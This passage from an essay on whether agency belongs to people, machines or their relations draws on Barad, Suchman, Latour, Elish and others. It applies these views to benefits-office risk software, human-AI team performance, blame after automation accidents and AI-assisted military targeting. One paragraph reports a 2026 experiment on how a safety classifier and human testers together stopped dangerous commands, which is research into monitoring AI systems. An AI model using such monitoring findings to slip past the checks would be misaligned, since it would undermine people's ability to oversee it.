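Barad starts from the physicist Niels Bohr's account of measurement. Measuring a particle's position requires an apparatus with fixed parts, while measuring its momentum requires movable parts, so one apparatus cannot do both. Bohr concluded that "position" has no meaning apart from an arrangement for measuring it. Similarly, light that passes through two slits forms a wave pattern, but the pattern disappears if the experimenter alters the apparatus to find out which slit each particle of light went through. Bohr attributed each result to the light and the apparatus together, and called that whole a "phenomenon".

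Bohr wrote mainly about what people can know, and Barad extends his idea to what exists. Barad uses "intra-action" to mean a relation within which two things become distinct, whereas "interaction" implies that they exist before they affect each other. Barad writes that "relata do not preexist relations", where relata are the things a relation connects. Each arrangement makes an "agential cut", a boundary between what does the measuring and what it measures.

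In *Intra actions interview of Karen Barad*, Barad says that individuals "do not not exist", but that they have no determinate character of their own outside their relations. The claim need not mean that a benefits officer and the software came into existence only when the officer first used it, which would be hard to believe.

Two audits can illustrate the idea. One counts how often officers depart from the software's recommendation, so it treats their decisions as separate from the software's. The other counts the wrong refusals that the whole office sends out, without separating the officers' decisions from the software's.

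However, the office can run both audits on the same claims in the same week, whereas a physicist can't find out which slit the light went through and keep the wave pattern. Barad denies arguing by analogy and sees no reason to confine Bohr's insight to the laboratory. But someone who applies that insight to an office still has to identify what corresponds to the two incompatible arrangements.

One good candidate for agency that emerges from relations between people and machines is an officer's judgement of a claim after seeing the software's risk band. Once the officer has seen the band, they cannot judge that claim as if they hadn't, so there may be no fact about what they "really" think apart from the software. Researchers can still measure how judgements differ on average by showing the band to one randomly chosen group and hiding it from another. The difference can be large, but it does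 not require a new theory of what exists, because people often change their minds when they are told something.

### Suchman and the photocopier

Lucy Suchman applied the relational view to computers, following earlier work on what people and machines can detect about each other. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she studied pairs of people using an unfamiliar photocopier with a computerised help system. The machine could detect only actions that changed its state, such as pressing a button or lifting the cover, so it could not detect the users' discussions of what an instruction meant. If they misunderstood an instruction but did something the machine registered as correct, it went on to the next step, and they took this as a sign that they had understood it.

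Suchman later adopted Barad's "intra-action" to question the phrase "human-computer interaction", which implies that a user and a computer are each already complete before they exchange messages. In Suchman's account, their encounters and the designers' earlier work establish what counts as the user and what counts as the machine. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) quotes a 2016 passage by Suchman and Jutta Weber describing agency as an effect of practices that "either conjoin humans and machines or delineate differences between them".

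This version is easier to apply to an office than Barad's because it concerns boundaries that people visibly draw. When the benefits software's designers limited the officer's reply to "approve" or "refuse", they decided which parts of the officer's work would reach the machine. An hour spent worrying about a claim falls outside that boundary, as the photocopier users' conversation did.

### Do the parts exist first?

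In Pickering's account, the simplest of the three, Glaser and his liquids existed before he worked with them, and both then changed. For Barad, people and machines get their boundaries and properties only within their relation. Suchman is closer to Barad, but insists that writers should explain how people and machines differ.

Latour's position is harder to classify. In *Pandora's Hope* he describes a link that modifies "the original two", which implies that two things existed before the link. He also asks readers to imagine the parts of a device before anyone brought them together, when each was going its own way. But later in the chapter, he says that humans do not exist as humans without the things that enable them to act. The abstract of one of his 1994 articles is more extreme, stating that there is "no sense" in which a human or a technique "can be said ...".

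Latour's example of an abandoned gunner suggests a milder reading. Without a gun, he says, the gunner is still a human but not a soldier. Similarly, nobody is a benefits officer without a benefits office. On this reading, relations create roles and the powers that go with them, but not the people who fill the roles.

The evidence from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline fits this milder reading. Workers there often did not follow faulty risk scores, and many had learnt the job before the scores were introduced. They seem to have brought their ability to judge cases to their work with the scores, though the telephone calls and county records helped them use it.

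### Two kinds of emergence

"Emerge" can also mean several things. A property is weakly emergent if the parts lack it separately but someone could in principle derive it from the parts and their arrangement. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and this follows from how drivers brake and how far apart they are. A property is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it even with complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement. Philosophers who believe in strong emergence usually give consciousness as the example.

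Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, described a system with a weakly emergent ability in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). As an airliner slows to land, its crew extend flaps and slats to change the shape of the wings. Each shape has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew work out the weight, find the card that lists the speeds for it, and slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of each airspeed dial. During the approach, the pilots can compare the needle with the markers instead of recalling the numbers.

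Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. The markers let the pilots look instead of remember, but do not improve the pilots' own memories. Someone who knew the cards, the dials, the markers and the crew's procedures could still work out how the cockpit remembers the speeds and predict what would happen if a pilot set a marker wrongly.

Pickering uses "emergent" in yet another sense. In *Being In An Environment* (2021), he calls agency "emergent in practice in a brutal sense", meaning that nobody can predict how a material set-up will perform or how people will react to it. Glaser could not have foreseen that his triggers would fail, but he could explain the failure afterwards from the speed of the chamber and the lifetime of the tracks. Something can therefore be emergent in Pickering's sense and still only weakly emergent.

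The relational view claims that an office can do things that neither its officers nor its software could do alone. This claim requires only weak emergence. The military policy brief that places human and machine agency on a spectrum also requires only weak emergence. Strong emergence would make the relational view hard to apply, because a manager who knew everything about the officers, the software and the rules still could not predict how the office would behave, and could only guess at how to redesign it.

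But weak emergence does not rule out agency in the person or the machine. A whole can have abilities that its parts lack even when one of those parts is an agent. The cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, for example, and the pilots can still decide to abandon the landing. Someone who denies the pilots any agency of their own needs a further argument, such as Barad's. Barad's position is not a form of strong emergence, because both kinds of emergence start from parts that already have properties, and Barad denies that parts have properties before they relate.

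### When a person checks a machine

Suppose that software makes mistakes on 10 of 100 claims. An officer who judged those ten without seeing the software's answers would get eight right. When the officer sees the software's answers first, they catch only three of the mistakes. Seven remain, assuming that the officer leaves the 90 correct answers alone, whereas a manager might have expected two based on how well the officer judges without the software.

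The manager was wrong to test the officer and the software separately. The manager needed to know how many mistakes this officer catches after seeing this software's answers. The number is three, and no test of either alone would reveal it. The relational view is right to this extent, because the performance is that of the officer and the software together.

A result can depend on both a person and a device without the combination being an agent. A proofreader might find eight of ten misprints by daylight and three by candlelight. The result depends on both the reader and the candle, but nobody would say that they decided together which misprints to correct. The conditioning view also explains the officer's result, since the display made it harder for the officer to use an ability they already had.

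Agency involves choosing and acting for reasons, and a count of errors does not show whose reasons led to the action. Better evidence of joint agency would be a goal that the officer and the software keep pursuing together when circumstances change, and that nobody involved holds separately. Latour claimed to find a new goal in the gunman and the gun, but he described it as something the gunman wants.

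A person's review can also make the machine's results worse. Suppose the officer working alone would make 15 mistakes in the 100 claims. When reviewing the software's answers, the officer corrects three of its ten mistakes but changes four correct answers to wrong ones. That leaves 11 mistakes, fewer than the officer would make alone but more than the software would.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks. Tasks that involved creating something, such as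 text, showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance, and they supplied only about a tenth of the results.

Combining people with AI tended to improve on the people's performance when they were better than the AI, but to fall short of the AI's performance when the AI was better. In one of the experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

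This supports a modest relational view, since averaging the separate scores could not give 90% or 69%. It fits less well with the view that the partners have no abilities before they meet. If that were so, their solo scores should not help predict how they do together. Barad could reply that a test taken alone is also a relation, between a person and a test. That is true, but the person's ability still carries over from one relation to the other.

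Newer results show that outcomes depend heavily on how people and software are combined. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937 and the testers stopped 143, including six that the classifier would have allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands if either could stop one, but only 137 if both had to object.

The difference between 943 and 137 is a clear case of weak emergence, because anyone can derive it from the separate results and the rule for combining them. The calculation ignores safe commands that the testers or the classifier might block by mistake. It also assumes the testers would have behaved the same if they had known about the classifier. That may be wrong, since in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, even the order of judgements affected how often physicians overruled a failing AI.

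### Agency as something other people grant

Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle, who work on the social study of technology, tie agency to accountability. In *Agents without Agency*, they argue that agency is a status that people give one another, and sometimes machines, in particular situations, rather than a quantity that a person or an AI model has more or less of. They therefore want researchers to ask when people treat something as an agent.

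The anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman divide distributed agency into two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, being entitled to act, and having a duty to act. A benefits officer who uses software to sort claims has all three kinds of accountability, because a manager can criticise a refusal, the law entitles the officer to make it, and the officer has a duty to decide. Nobody expects the software to answer for how it rates a claim.

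Timaite and Castelle used these dimensions to compare six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and the design of behaviour, but only one included any form of accountability. Timaite and Castelle suggest that society should "license" the agency of AI systems for particular purposes, and withdraw the licence if necessary, as California has done with self-driving cars. They also criticise actor-network theory for neglecting power and accountability.

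People can, however, hold the wrong party to account. If claimants blame the officer for a rating that the software produced, their blame does not give the officer any control over the rating. An account of agency must allow that the claimants are mistaken, so it needs facts about what the officer could have done. The flexibility dimension supplies some of those facts, but it also brings back abilities, which many people would call capacities of the officer.

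A more direct argument against treating agency as a capacity is that having good judgement does not guarantee acting on it. Many proposals for governing AI put a person in charge of a machine because people can reason, understand context and make value judgements. But the same person can also get tired, lose concentration, defer to the machine and forget skills through lack of practice. An office that employs someone for their judgement also takes on these weaknesses, which may determine what the person does instead.

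The proposed alternative defines agency as impact. On this account, an ultrasound scanner is an agent only when a doctor relies on its images. Impact varies in degree and can come from setting goals, gathering information, evaluating it, acting, designing the system or regulating it. A commander who sets the goal but accepts every target the software identifies may have less agency than the software.

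On this account, unlike most relational accounts, both a system and its parts can be agents. If only the whole could be an agent, it would be hard to know which system to count as the whole. A radar operator and a radar form one system, which belongs to an air-defence unit, which belongs to an army, which may belong to an alliance. If only the largest system had agency, nobody inside it would have any.

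However, if agency is defined as impact, a die is an agent when someone rolls it to decide what to wear. That use of the word is consistent, but it no longer refers to acting for reasons, so the definition replaces the original question as much as it answers it. It also captures little about unused abilities. An officer who accepts every rating has little impact whether or not they could spot a bad one, but a manager who wants officers to intervene needs to know whether they could.

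### What belongs to the officer

The relational view fits some parts of the officer's agency better than others. It fits authority very well, because authority depends on other people's recognition. An officer who leaves to work in a supermarket loses that authority, however well they know the law.

The officer takes their knowledge of the law with them, at least until the law changes or they forget it, along with their ability to tell a frightened claimant from an evasive one. They may have acquired these skills by working with other people and with machines, but the skills still belong to them, just as someone who learnt to swim from a teacher can swim without the teacher.

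The ability to catch the software's mistakes is somewhere between the two. It depends on what the officer knows, but also on whether the screen shows the reason for a rating, whether the officer sees the rating before or after reading the file, and whether the officer can recognise the kinds of mistakes the software makes. An officer who catches eight mistakes in ten with one product may catch only three in ten with another.

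An office that takes this seriously would test its officers and software together, under their normal caseload, and repeat the test after every update. It would not have to decide whether the officer and the software were separate agents beforehand, and a defender of the conditioning view would recommend the same test.

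## Does the relational view lose the difference between people and machines, and with it responsibility?

An office can measure how well its officers and software work together without deciding which of them is an agent. That question is harder to avoid when a claimant wrongly loses a month's money and asks who was at fault. On the relational view, agency belongs to the whole arrangement of officer, software and rules, which nobody can complain to. Critics think the view creates this difficulty by describing people and machines as if they were the same sort of thing.

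### Scallops and door closers

The sociologist Harry Collins defends symmetry, an older idea of equal treatment that applies to beliefs. His example in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism* (2014) is the Catholic Mass. Many people in Northern Ireland think the bread and wine only represent the body and blood of Christ, while many in the south of the island think they become the body and blood. Researchers who explain this symmetrically trace both beliefs to upbringing and leave open which is true. In an asymmetrical explanation, they trace only the mistaken belief to upbringing and assume the other group simply saw the truth. Collins prefers symmetry partly because researchers who decide which belief is true may just be following their own upbringing. He advises them to act as though the natural world had no effect on what people come to believe about it.

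Michel Callon and Bruno Latour treated people and things equally. Callon wrote about marine biologists who tried to cultivate scallops in a French bay. He counted the scallops among the participants because the plan depended on their larvae attaching to the biologists' collectors. Latour wrote about the door closer, a device that shuts a door behind people, as a porter could.

Collins and Yearley (1992) attacked both papers in *Epistemological chicken*. Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, summarised the charge as a return to technical determinism and to naturalism, which explains beliefs by how nature is. Callon and Latour replied that their own approach was the only way out of the quandary their critics had created for themselves.

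The case of Allegheny County's faulty risk scores partly supports both sides. Researchers had to recalculate what the scores should have been to tell that child-welfare workers had resisted the wrong ones. They would have missed this if they had explained every decision by the workers' training and habits and left out what the software did. But they also needed statistical skill and the county's account of the fault, which supports Collins and Yearley's worry that sociologists who want to describe what a thing did must rely on the experts who understand it.

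Neither point requires describing the workers and the software in the same terms. The usual argument for doing so is the one *Material Agency* (Kirchhoff, 2009) calls an "argument by parity". According to this argument, if a person and a technology are coordinated so closely that they make up an activity together, there is no principled reason to call only one of them an agent. But two things can both be necessary for a result and contribute in different ways. For example, a loaf needs both yeast and a baker, but only the baker can decide to make something else.

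Defenders of treating people and machines alike can reply that they deliberately use "actor" for anything that affects the outcome, and decide later how the actors differ. This is a sensible way to begin an accident investigation, when nobody yet knows whether to look at the pilot, a sensor or the maintenance schedule, but it becomes misleading if the investigators never examine how these differ.

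### Acting for reasons

In *Some Thoughts on Agency*, the anthropologist Bonnie Nardi attributes agency to things without making them equal to people. She describes three kinds of agency, more than one of which may be present in a situation. Need-based agency means forming and acting on intentions to meet one's own biological or cultural needs. Delegated agency means carrying out somebody else's intentions. Conditional agency means producing effects that nobody intended, which anything can do.

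A benefits officer has need-based, delegated and conditional agency. The officer wants to keep the job, applies rules that a legislature wrote, and may unknowingly raise the risk band of similar claimants with each refusal. The software has delegated and conditional agency but no needs of its own. Nardi adds that designing more things creates more opportunities for unintended effects.

Delegation covers a wide range, from a door closer to an AI agent. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats software's agency as a matter of degree. In this account, software has more agency the less its users have to specify how it should reach a goal, and the more it affects the world without a person in between. It also has more agency if it acts as though it were pursuing a measurable objective, and if it makes linked decisions over a long period.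 By these criteria, benefits software that only assigns a risk band has little agency, and a coding agent that works for hours on its own has a lot.

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. They also insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system. Both claims are reasonable, but together they imply that people can be responsible for things they do not fully control.

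People who behave automatically also seem to blur the difference between people and machines. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) discusses Noah, a boy whose story is a composite based on two research projects in child psychotherapy. Noah was in kindergarten when the COVID-19 pandemic reached Germany. He learnt to wash his hands to protect his family, and within two years the habit had become a compulsion. Three years after that, his family found him a therapist and heard about a trial of a "smart wristband". It measures skin conductance and changes in heart rate, and gives a gentle impulse when stress rises, so that the wearer can use what they have learnt in therapy to resist the urge.

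Kropp and Renner point out that Noah's washing began as something he had a reason to do and then became automatic. They think software is more purposive than most human behaviour because it follows if-then rules. They conclude that purpose does not separate people from machines, and they call what Noah, the wristband and the therapists do together "co-agency".

But steadily pursuing a goal is different from acting for reasons. Noah can think his washing is senseless, want to stop, and look for help, while the wristband cannot find its own threshold senseless. Kropp and Renner rely on this difference themselves when they write that the device should help Noah regain the ability to make conscious decisions.

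Relational writers can accept that people and machines differ. Suchman, for example, wants an account of the asymmetries between them as well as their relations. One of her examples is Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia. During an operation, the work of keeping the patient alive passes from the patient's body to an arrangement of staff, machines and routines, and then back. For a few hours, the patient's capacities therefore depend heavily on relations. The relations between patient and machine are also very unequal, since only the patient needs them to survive.

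### Dry salt

Salt dissolves only in a liquid such as water, but a dry grain is still soluble. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, meaning a tendency to do something in suitable conditions. Dissolving requires both salt and water, but the tendency depends on the structure of the salt, whose charged particles water can pull apart. Sand has a different structure, so it does not dissolve in the same water.

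The example exposes a gap in some arguments for the relational view. Even if an effect needs two things, the power to produce it may still belong to one of them. Latour is right that a Boeing 747 cannot carry passengers without airports and air-traffic controllers, but even a parked 747 has a capacity to fly that airports and controllers could not give a bus.

If human agency is the capacity to choose and act for reasons, it looks like a disposition too. An officer on holiday still knows how to assess claims.

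A defender of the relational view has three good replies. One is that some dispositions depend on things outside their owner. A key can no longer open a door after a locksmith changes the lock, although the key itself stays the same. An officer's skill at spotting one product's mistakes can disappear in the same way. If a software update makes those mistakes look more plausible, the officer may miss them without having forgotten anything.

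Another reply is that people have no single level of ability to measure. The officer in the earlier example would catch eight of the software's ten mistakes without seeing its answers, but catches only three after seeing them. It would be arbitrary to call eight the officer's real ability and three a distortion. But both figures describe the officer, because a disposition is always a tendency to behave a certain way under certain conditions. Solubility, for example, is a property of sugar even though sugar dissolves faster in hot tea than in cold.

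Conditions can also hide an ability without removing it. A vase packed in foam does not break when someone drops the box, but it is still fragile. A target of forty seconds per claim may similarly stop an officer from using good judgement they still have. Dropping the target would then help the officer at once, while a training course would teach them what they already know.

The most serious reply is that people lose skills they don't use, whereas salt stays soluble even if it is never dissolved. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The standard remedy for a stall is to lower the nose.

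Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. Some commentators think the loss of manual skill was a main reason the pilots failed to recover. If so, years of working with the automation had changed what these pilots could do even after it switched off.

The relation between a person and a machine can therefore create or destroy an ability over time, which the example of salt and water doesn't show. But an examiner could still have tested each pilot in a simulator the day before the flight and found out who could recover from a stall. A person's present abilities are still facts about that person, even though past relations shaped them.

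### What a designer should change

Researchers who study organisations use "sociomateriality" for the idea that the social and the material are inseparable in practice. Critics say this makes it hard to explain anything in particular. In *Sociomateriality: Taking the wrong turning?* (2013), Alistair Mutch argued that such work says too little about specific technologies and wider social structures. Paul Leonardi, who has used the term himself, argued the same year that it is easier to study how people and technologies become entangled if one starts by treating them as distinct.

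The complaint has practical consequences. If a consultant tells the benefits office only that its officers, software, rules and queue constitute one another, the office still does not know whether to buy new software or hire more officers.

The natural reply is that the office can change one component and see how the whole system performs. Suppose it tries two changes, showing the reason for each risk rating and giving officers more time per claim. It then counts how many of every ten software mistakes the officers catch.

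| | Usual time | More time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reasons shown | 3 | 4 |
| Reasons shown | 4 | 8 |

The office should make both changes if it can afford them, since either one alone achieves little. But it cannot say how much of the total gain of five comes from showing the reasons, because either change adds one if made first and four if made second. Averaging the two orders would credit each change with 2.5, but this would be a convention for sharing out credit. The relational view is right that the result does not divide naturally between the components, but the office can know what to change without dividing it.

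A follower of Barad might object that the office has not changed one thing and kept the rest the same, because seeing the reasons for ratings makes someone a different sort of officer. That may be true, but the test is still valid because the figures reflect all the effects of the change, including those on the officers.

Leonardi's work, as Kropp and Renner use it, is more useful to designers than the general idea of entanglement. In this account, human and technical agency build on each other in steps, and each step leaves something that shapes later decisions. For example, the makers of Noah's wristband may reuse control code from an earlier product, whose limits nobody on the new project knows. Therapists may then plan treatment around what the device can measure. A designer who knows this order of events can look for the reused code before treatment plans depend on it.

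Investigators can also ask what would have happened if one component had been different. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. The car was a modified Volvo with its own safety features, which were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Elish, these features would have been expected to stop the car before it reached the pedestrian. This is an estimate rather than an experimental result, but it identifies one change that could have saved her life even with the same road, pedestrian and person behind the wheel.

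### The moral crumple zone

The person behind the wheel was a safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down just before the crash, and news programmes played it repeatedly. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the automatic braking had been off.

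Elish calls the driver's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Displays contributed heavily to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, one of Elish's main examples. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. Workers had also left some backup valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated that they were closed. No instrument directly showed the operators the amount of cooling water, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks,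 the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

The pilots of Flight 447 also had misleading signals. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The control sticks gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. American news reports concentrated mostly on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the fact that the manufacturer knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

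Elish traces part of this pattern to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Responsibility stays with the pilot even though, in Elish's words, "control has been effectively distributed".

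Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, while the screen indicated to the technician that the dose had not been delivered. Newspapers reported a computer error. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found fault with the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except their patients' pain.

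These cases show how blame can be misplaced, but not how often it is. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, and mainly examines American news coverage rather than legal liability. The people blamed also had some control. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the safety driver in Tempe could have watched the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

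The idea of a moral crumple zone depends on both the relational view and individual ability. An investigator who looks only at the operator will not find the closed valves or the missing instrument. But to call the blame misplaced, the investigator also has to know what the operator could have noticed and done. If operators had no abilities of their own, there would be no difference between fair and unfair blame.

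### Who answers for Noah's wristband?

Kropp and Renner draw the more radical conclusion from co-agency that responsibility does not belong to separate people or machines and arises only within their relations. In Noah's case, nobody knows or controls enough to take responsibility for the whole network. His therapists depend on sensor data they cannot check, on technicians whose work they only partly understand, and on parents who see what happens at home. The wristband may also adjust its own thresholds as it collects data, which makes it harder to follow. Kropp and Renner recognise the danger that therapists, technicians and family members may each assume someone else is taking responsibility.

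To counter the danger, they propose guidelines on seven topics, including keeping the design open to revision, continually checking the data and the model, and watching for unintended consequences. For example, Noah might learn to rely on the wristband and never learn to notice his own stress.

People can still be responsible for particular things when nobody controls everything. Suppose the wristband stays silent while Noah's stress rises, because its thresholds come from adults. This could happen, since Kropp and Renner mention that comparative data for children are limited. No one would be responsible for the whole outcome, but the engineers would have to answer for using adult thresholds in a device for children, the clinic for approving it without asking about the thresholds, and the therapist for trusting the silence if Noah's hands were visibly getting worse.

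Kropp and Renner distinguish accountability, which concerns who must answer for what has happened, from responsibility, which concerns who should act in future. They note that particular people, never the AI itself, authorise the use of AI. They also recommend that therapists stay able to judge a patient's progress without the sensor data, as pilots practise landing without the autopilot. That advice makes sense only if the therapist has an ability that remains when the device is switched off.

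Noah is a composite and the problems with his wristband are hypothetical, so the case illustrates how responsibility might become unclear but isn't evidence that it does.

### Shared actions and shared blame

People sometimes treat blame as a fixed amount to divide among everyone and everything that contributed. On that view, if two of the five equal contributors to a wrongful refusal were programs, 40% of the blame would fall on things that cannot apologise, pay compensation or feel ashamed. The claimant would in effect have no one to hold responsible for that share.

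But one person's blame does not shrink because someone else is also to blame. If two guards fall asleep and a thief walks past them, each is fully to blame for sleeping. A person can also contribute to a refusal without deserving blame, as the claimant did by sending in the form. Shared agency therefore does not imply shared blame, and explaining what caused a refusal does not settle who did something wrong.

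In *Where the action is*, the sociologist Werner Rammert (2008) asks why we should not treat a combination of people and technical agents as a kind of collective actor, as we already do with organisations. We can hold a company or a government department to account because it has people who receive complaints, money to pay compensation and procedures for changing its rules. An officer and a piece of software, as a pair, have none of these. The benefits office has all of them, so it is a much better candidate for a collective actor than the pair.

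Whether people can be answerable for what they did not control depends on whether "answerable" means owing an explanation, having to put things right, or deserving blame. A minister may have to explain to parliament, and correct, a departmental mistake they did not know about, because those duties come with the office. Few people would think the minister a worse person for the mistake. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of their own. We do not blame the driver, but we expect them to feel something that a bystander would not, and perhaps to want to make amends.

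Blame is different, because it normally requires that the person could have known better and acted otherwise. Sometimes the chance to do so came before the harm. Chan and colleagues compare the people behind an AI system to employers, whom courts can hold liable for careless hiring when an employee harms someone. The employer may not have controlled the employee at the time, but did control whom to hire. Managers who buy software and set its deadlines are in a similar position, while the officer who works with it usually chose neither the software nor the deadlines.

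On Suchman's broader view, we meet our responsibility for technology by continuing to engage with it critically and practically, rather than by controlling it or giving it up. She thinks accountability depends less on finding an author than on understanding what an arrangement does and whom it helps or harms. This is good advice for designers, who can keep revising a system they never fully control. But a claimant who needs this month's rent also has to know who can reverse the decision.

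Suppose two officers each refuse a claimant whom the software rated "high" because of four house moves. The first has a letter from a women's refuge in the file and enough time to read it, but follows the rating. The second sees only the rating, has forty seconds to decide, and cannot contact the claimant. Both officers may owe the claimant an explanation, and the office owes the money in either case. Only the first officer deserves blame for the refusal. In the second case, the blame belongs to whoever decided that officers should work without the letter, enough time or a way to contact claimants.

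## Who or what decides when officers use AI targeting software?

An air strike can have hundreds of possible culprits, spread over several agencies and many years, while a wrongful benefits refusal has only a few. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead at the school and an adjacent pharmacy, most of them children. The US military was using an AI-assisted targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, in the campaign.

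### What Maven shows

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. The Maven Smart System is its main software platform, and the data company Palantir is the lead contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on the Pentagon's public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by Katrina Manson to describe the platform.

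The user sees a map that combines intelligence from many sources. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for possible targets and put a yellow box around what they find. Analysts are responsible for reviewing the labels.

In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects one of these targets and compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could hit it. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. The user picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

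Maven has also included a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which appears to let analysts ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS bases much of its account of the language model on Palantir's own material, including a 2023 demonstration of features the company was still planning.

Every step in the demonstrated sequence leads towards a strike. That fits Schwarz's worry that military interfaces prompt people to act and so weaken them as moral agents. But a demonstration meant to show off speed is unlikely to spend much time on an officer who decides to wait.

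Officers may also be able to change what they see. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), users of the general type of software to which Maven belongs can build their own displays and rearrange the steps of a task, for example so that several happen at once. A commander who wants fast results and one who wants every target checked twice could therefore have different workflows in the same product. This is a difficulty for the view that interfaces define human agency, because the interface would then partly reflect the commander's priorities.

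### How a target gets approved

A target can enter the system as a yellow box on live video or from a list drawn up in advance. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) explains how the list works. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, each with an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. Staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves it, usually a three-star officer or someone more senior if the target is sensitive.

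Commanders have to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, but they and their lawyers rely largely on intelligence about a building. A separate step, called target vetting, checks whether that intelligence is accurate. This step is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. A lawyer can therefore review a target and a general can approve it without anyone having recently checked what the building is.

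### From 2,000 people to 20

The best-known figure about Maven is that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published the analysis behind this figure in 2024, so it is not a sales claim. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, while CSIS attributes it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

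The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it counts only the people in the cell. Other people train the computer-vision models and maintain the target records, and a smaller cell still needs their work. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staffing, and it gives no rate of mistaken targets for either cell.

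Other figures rely more on claims by people with a stake in the programme. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's computer-vision models, told Manson that those models made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. Together, these gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but CSIS cites no measurement to support this.

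The spread of the software is better established. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences, and NATO allies use it too.

### The person at the end

In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, answered concerns about AI by saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", the Washington Post reported. But a year earlier, Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, had argued in her policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person at the end of the process may be "ornamental", appearing to have control but having little effect on the decision.

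International debate about military AI began with human control, which at first mostly meant control over the moment a weapon uses force. People "in the loop" authorise each attack, while people "on the loop" supervise a system that attacks by itself, and they may have a short time to stop it. Bode objects that rules requiring a person in or on the loop seldom allow for human limits. Some air-defence operators have only seconds to decide. Other operators have more data than they can read, or trust the software too much. They may still take the blame afterwards, a problem Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

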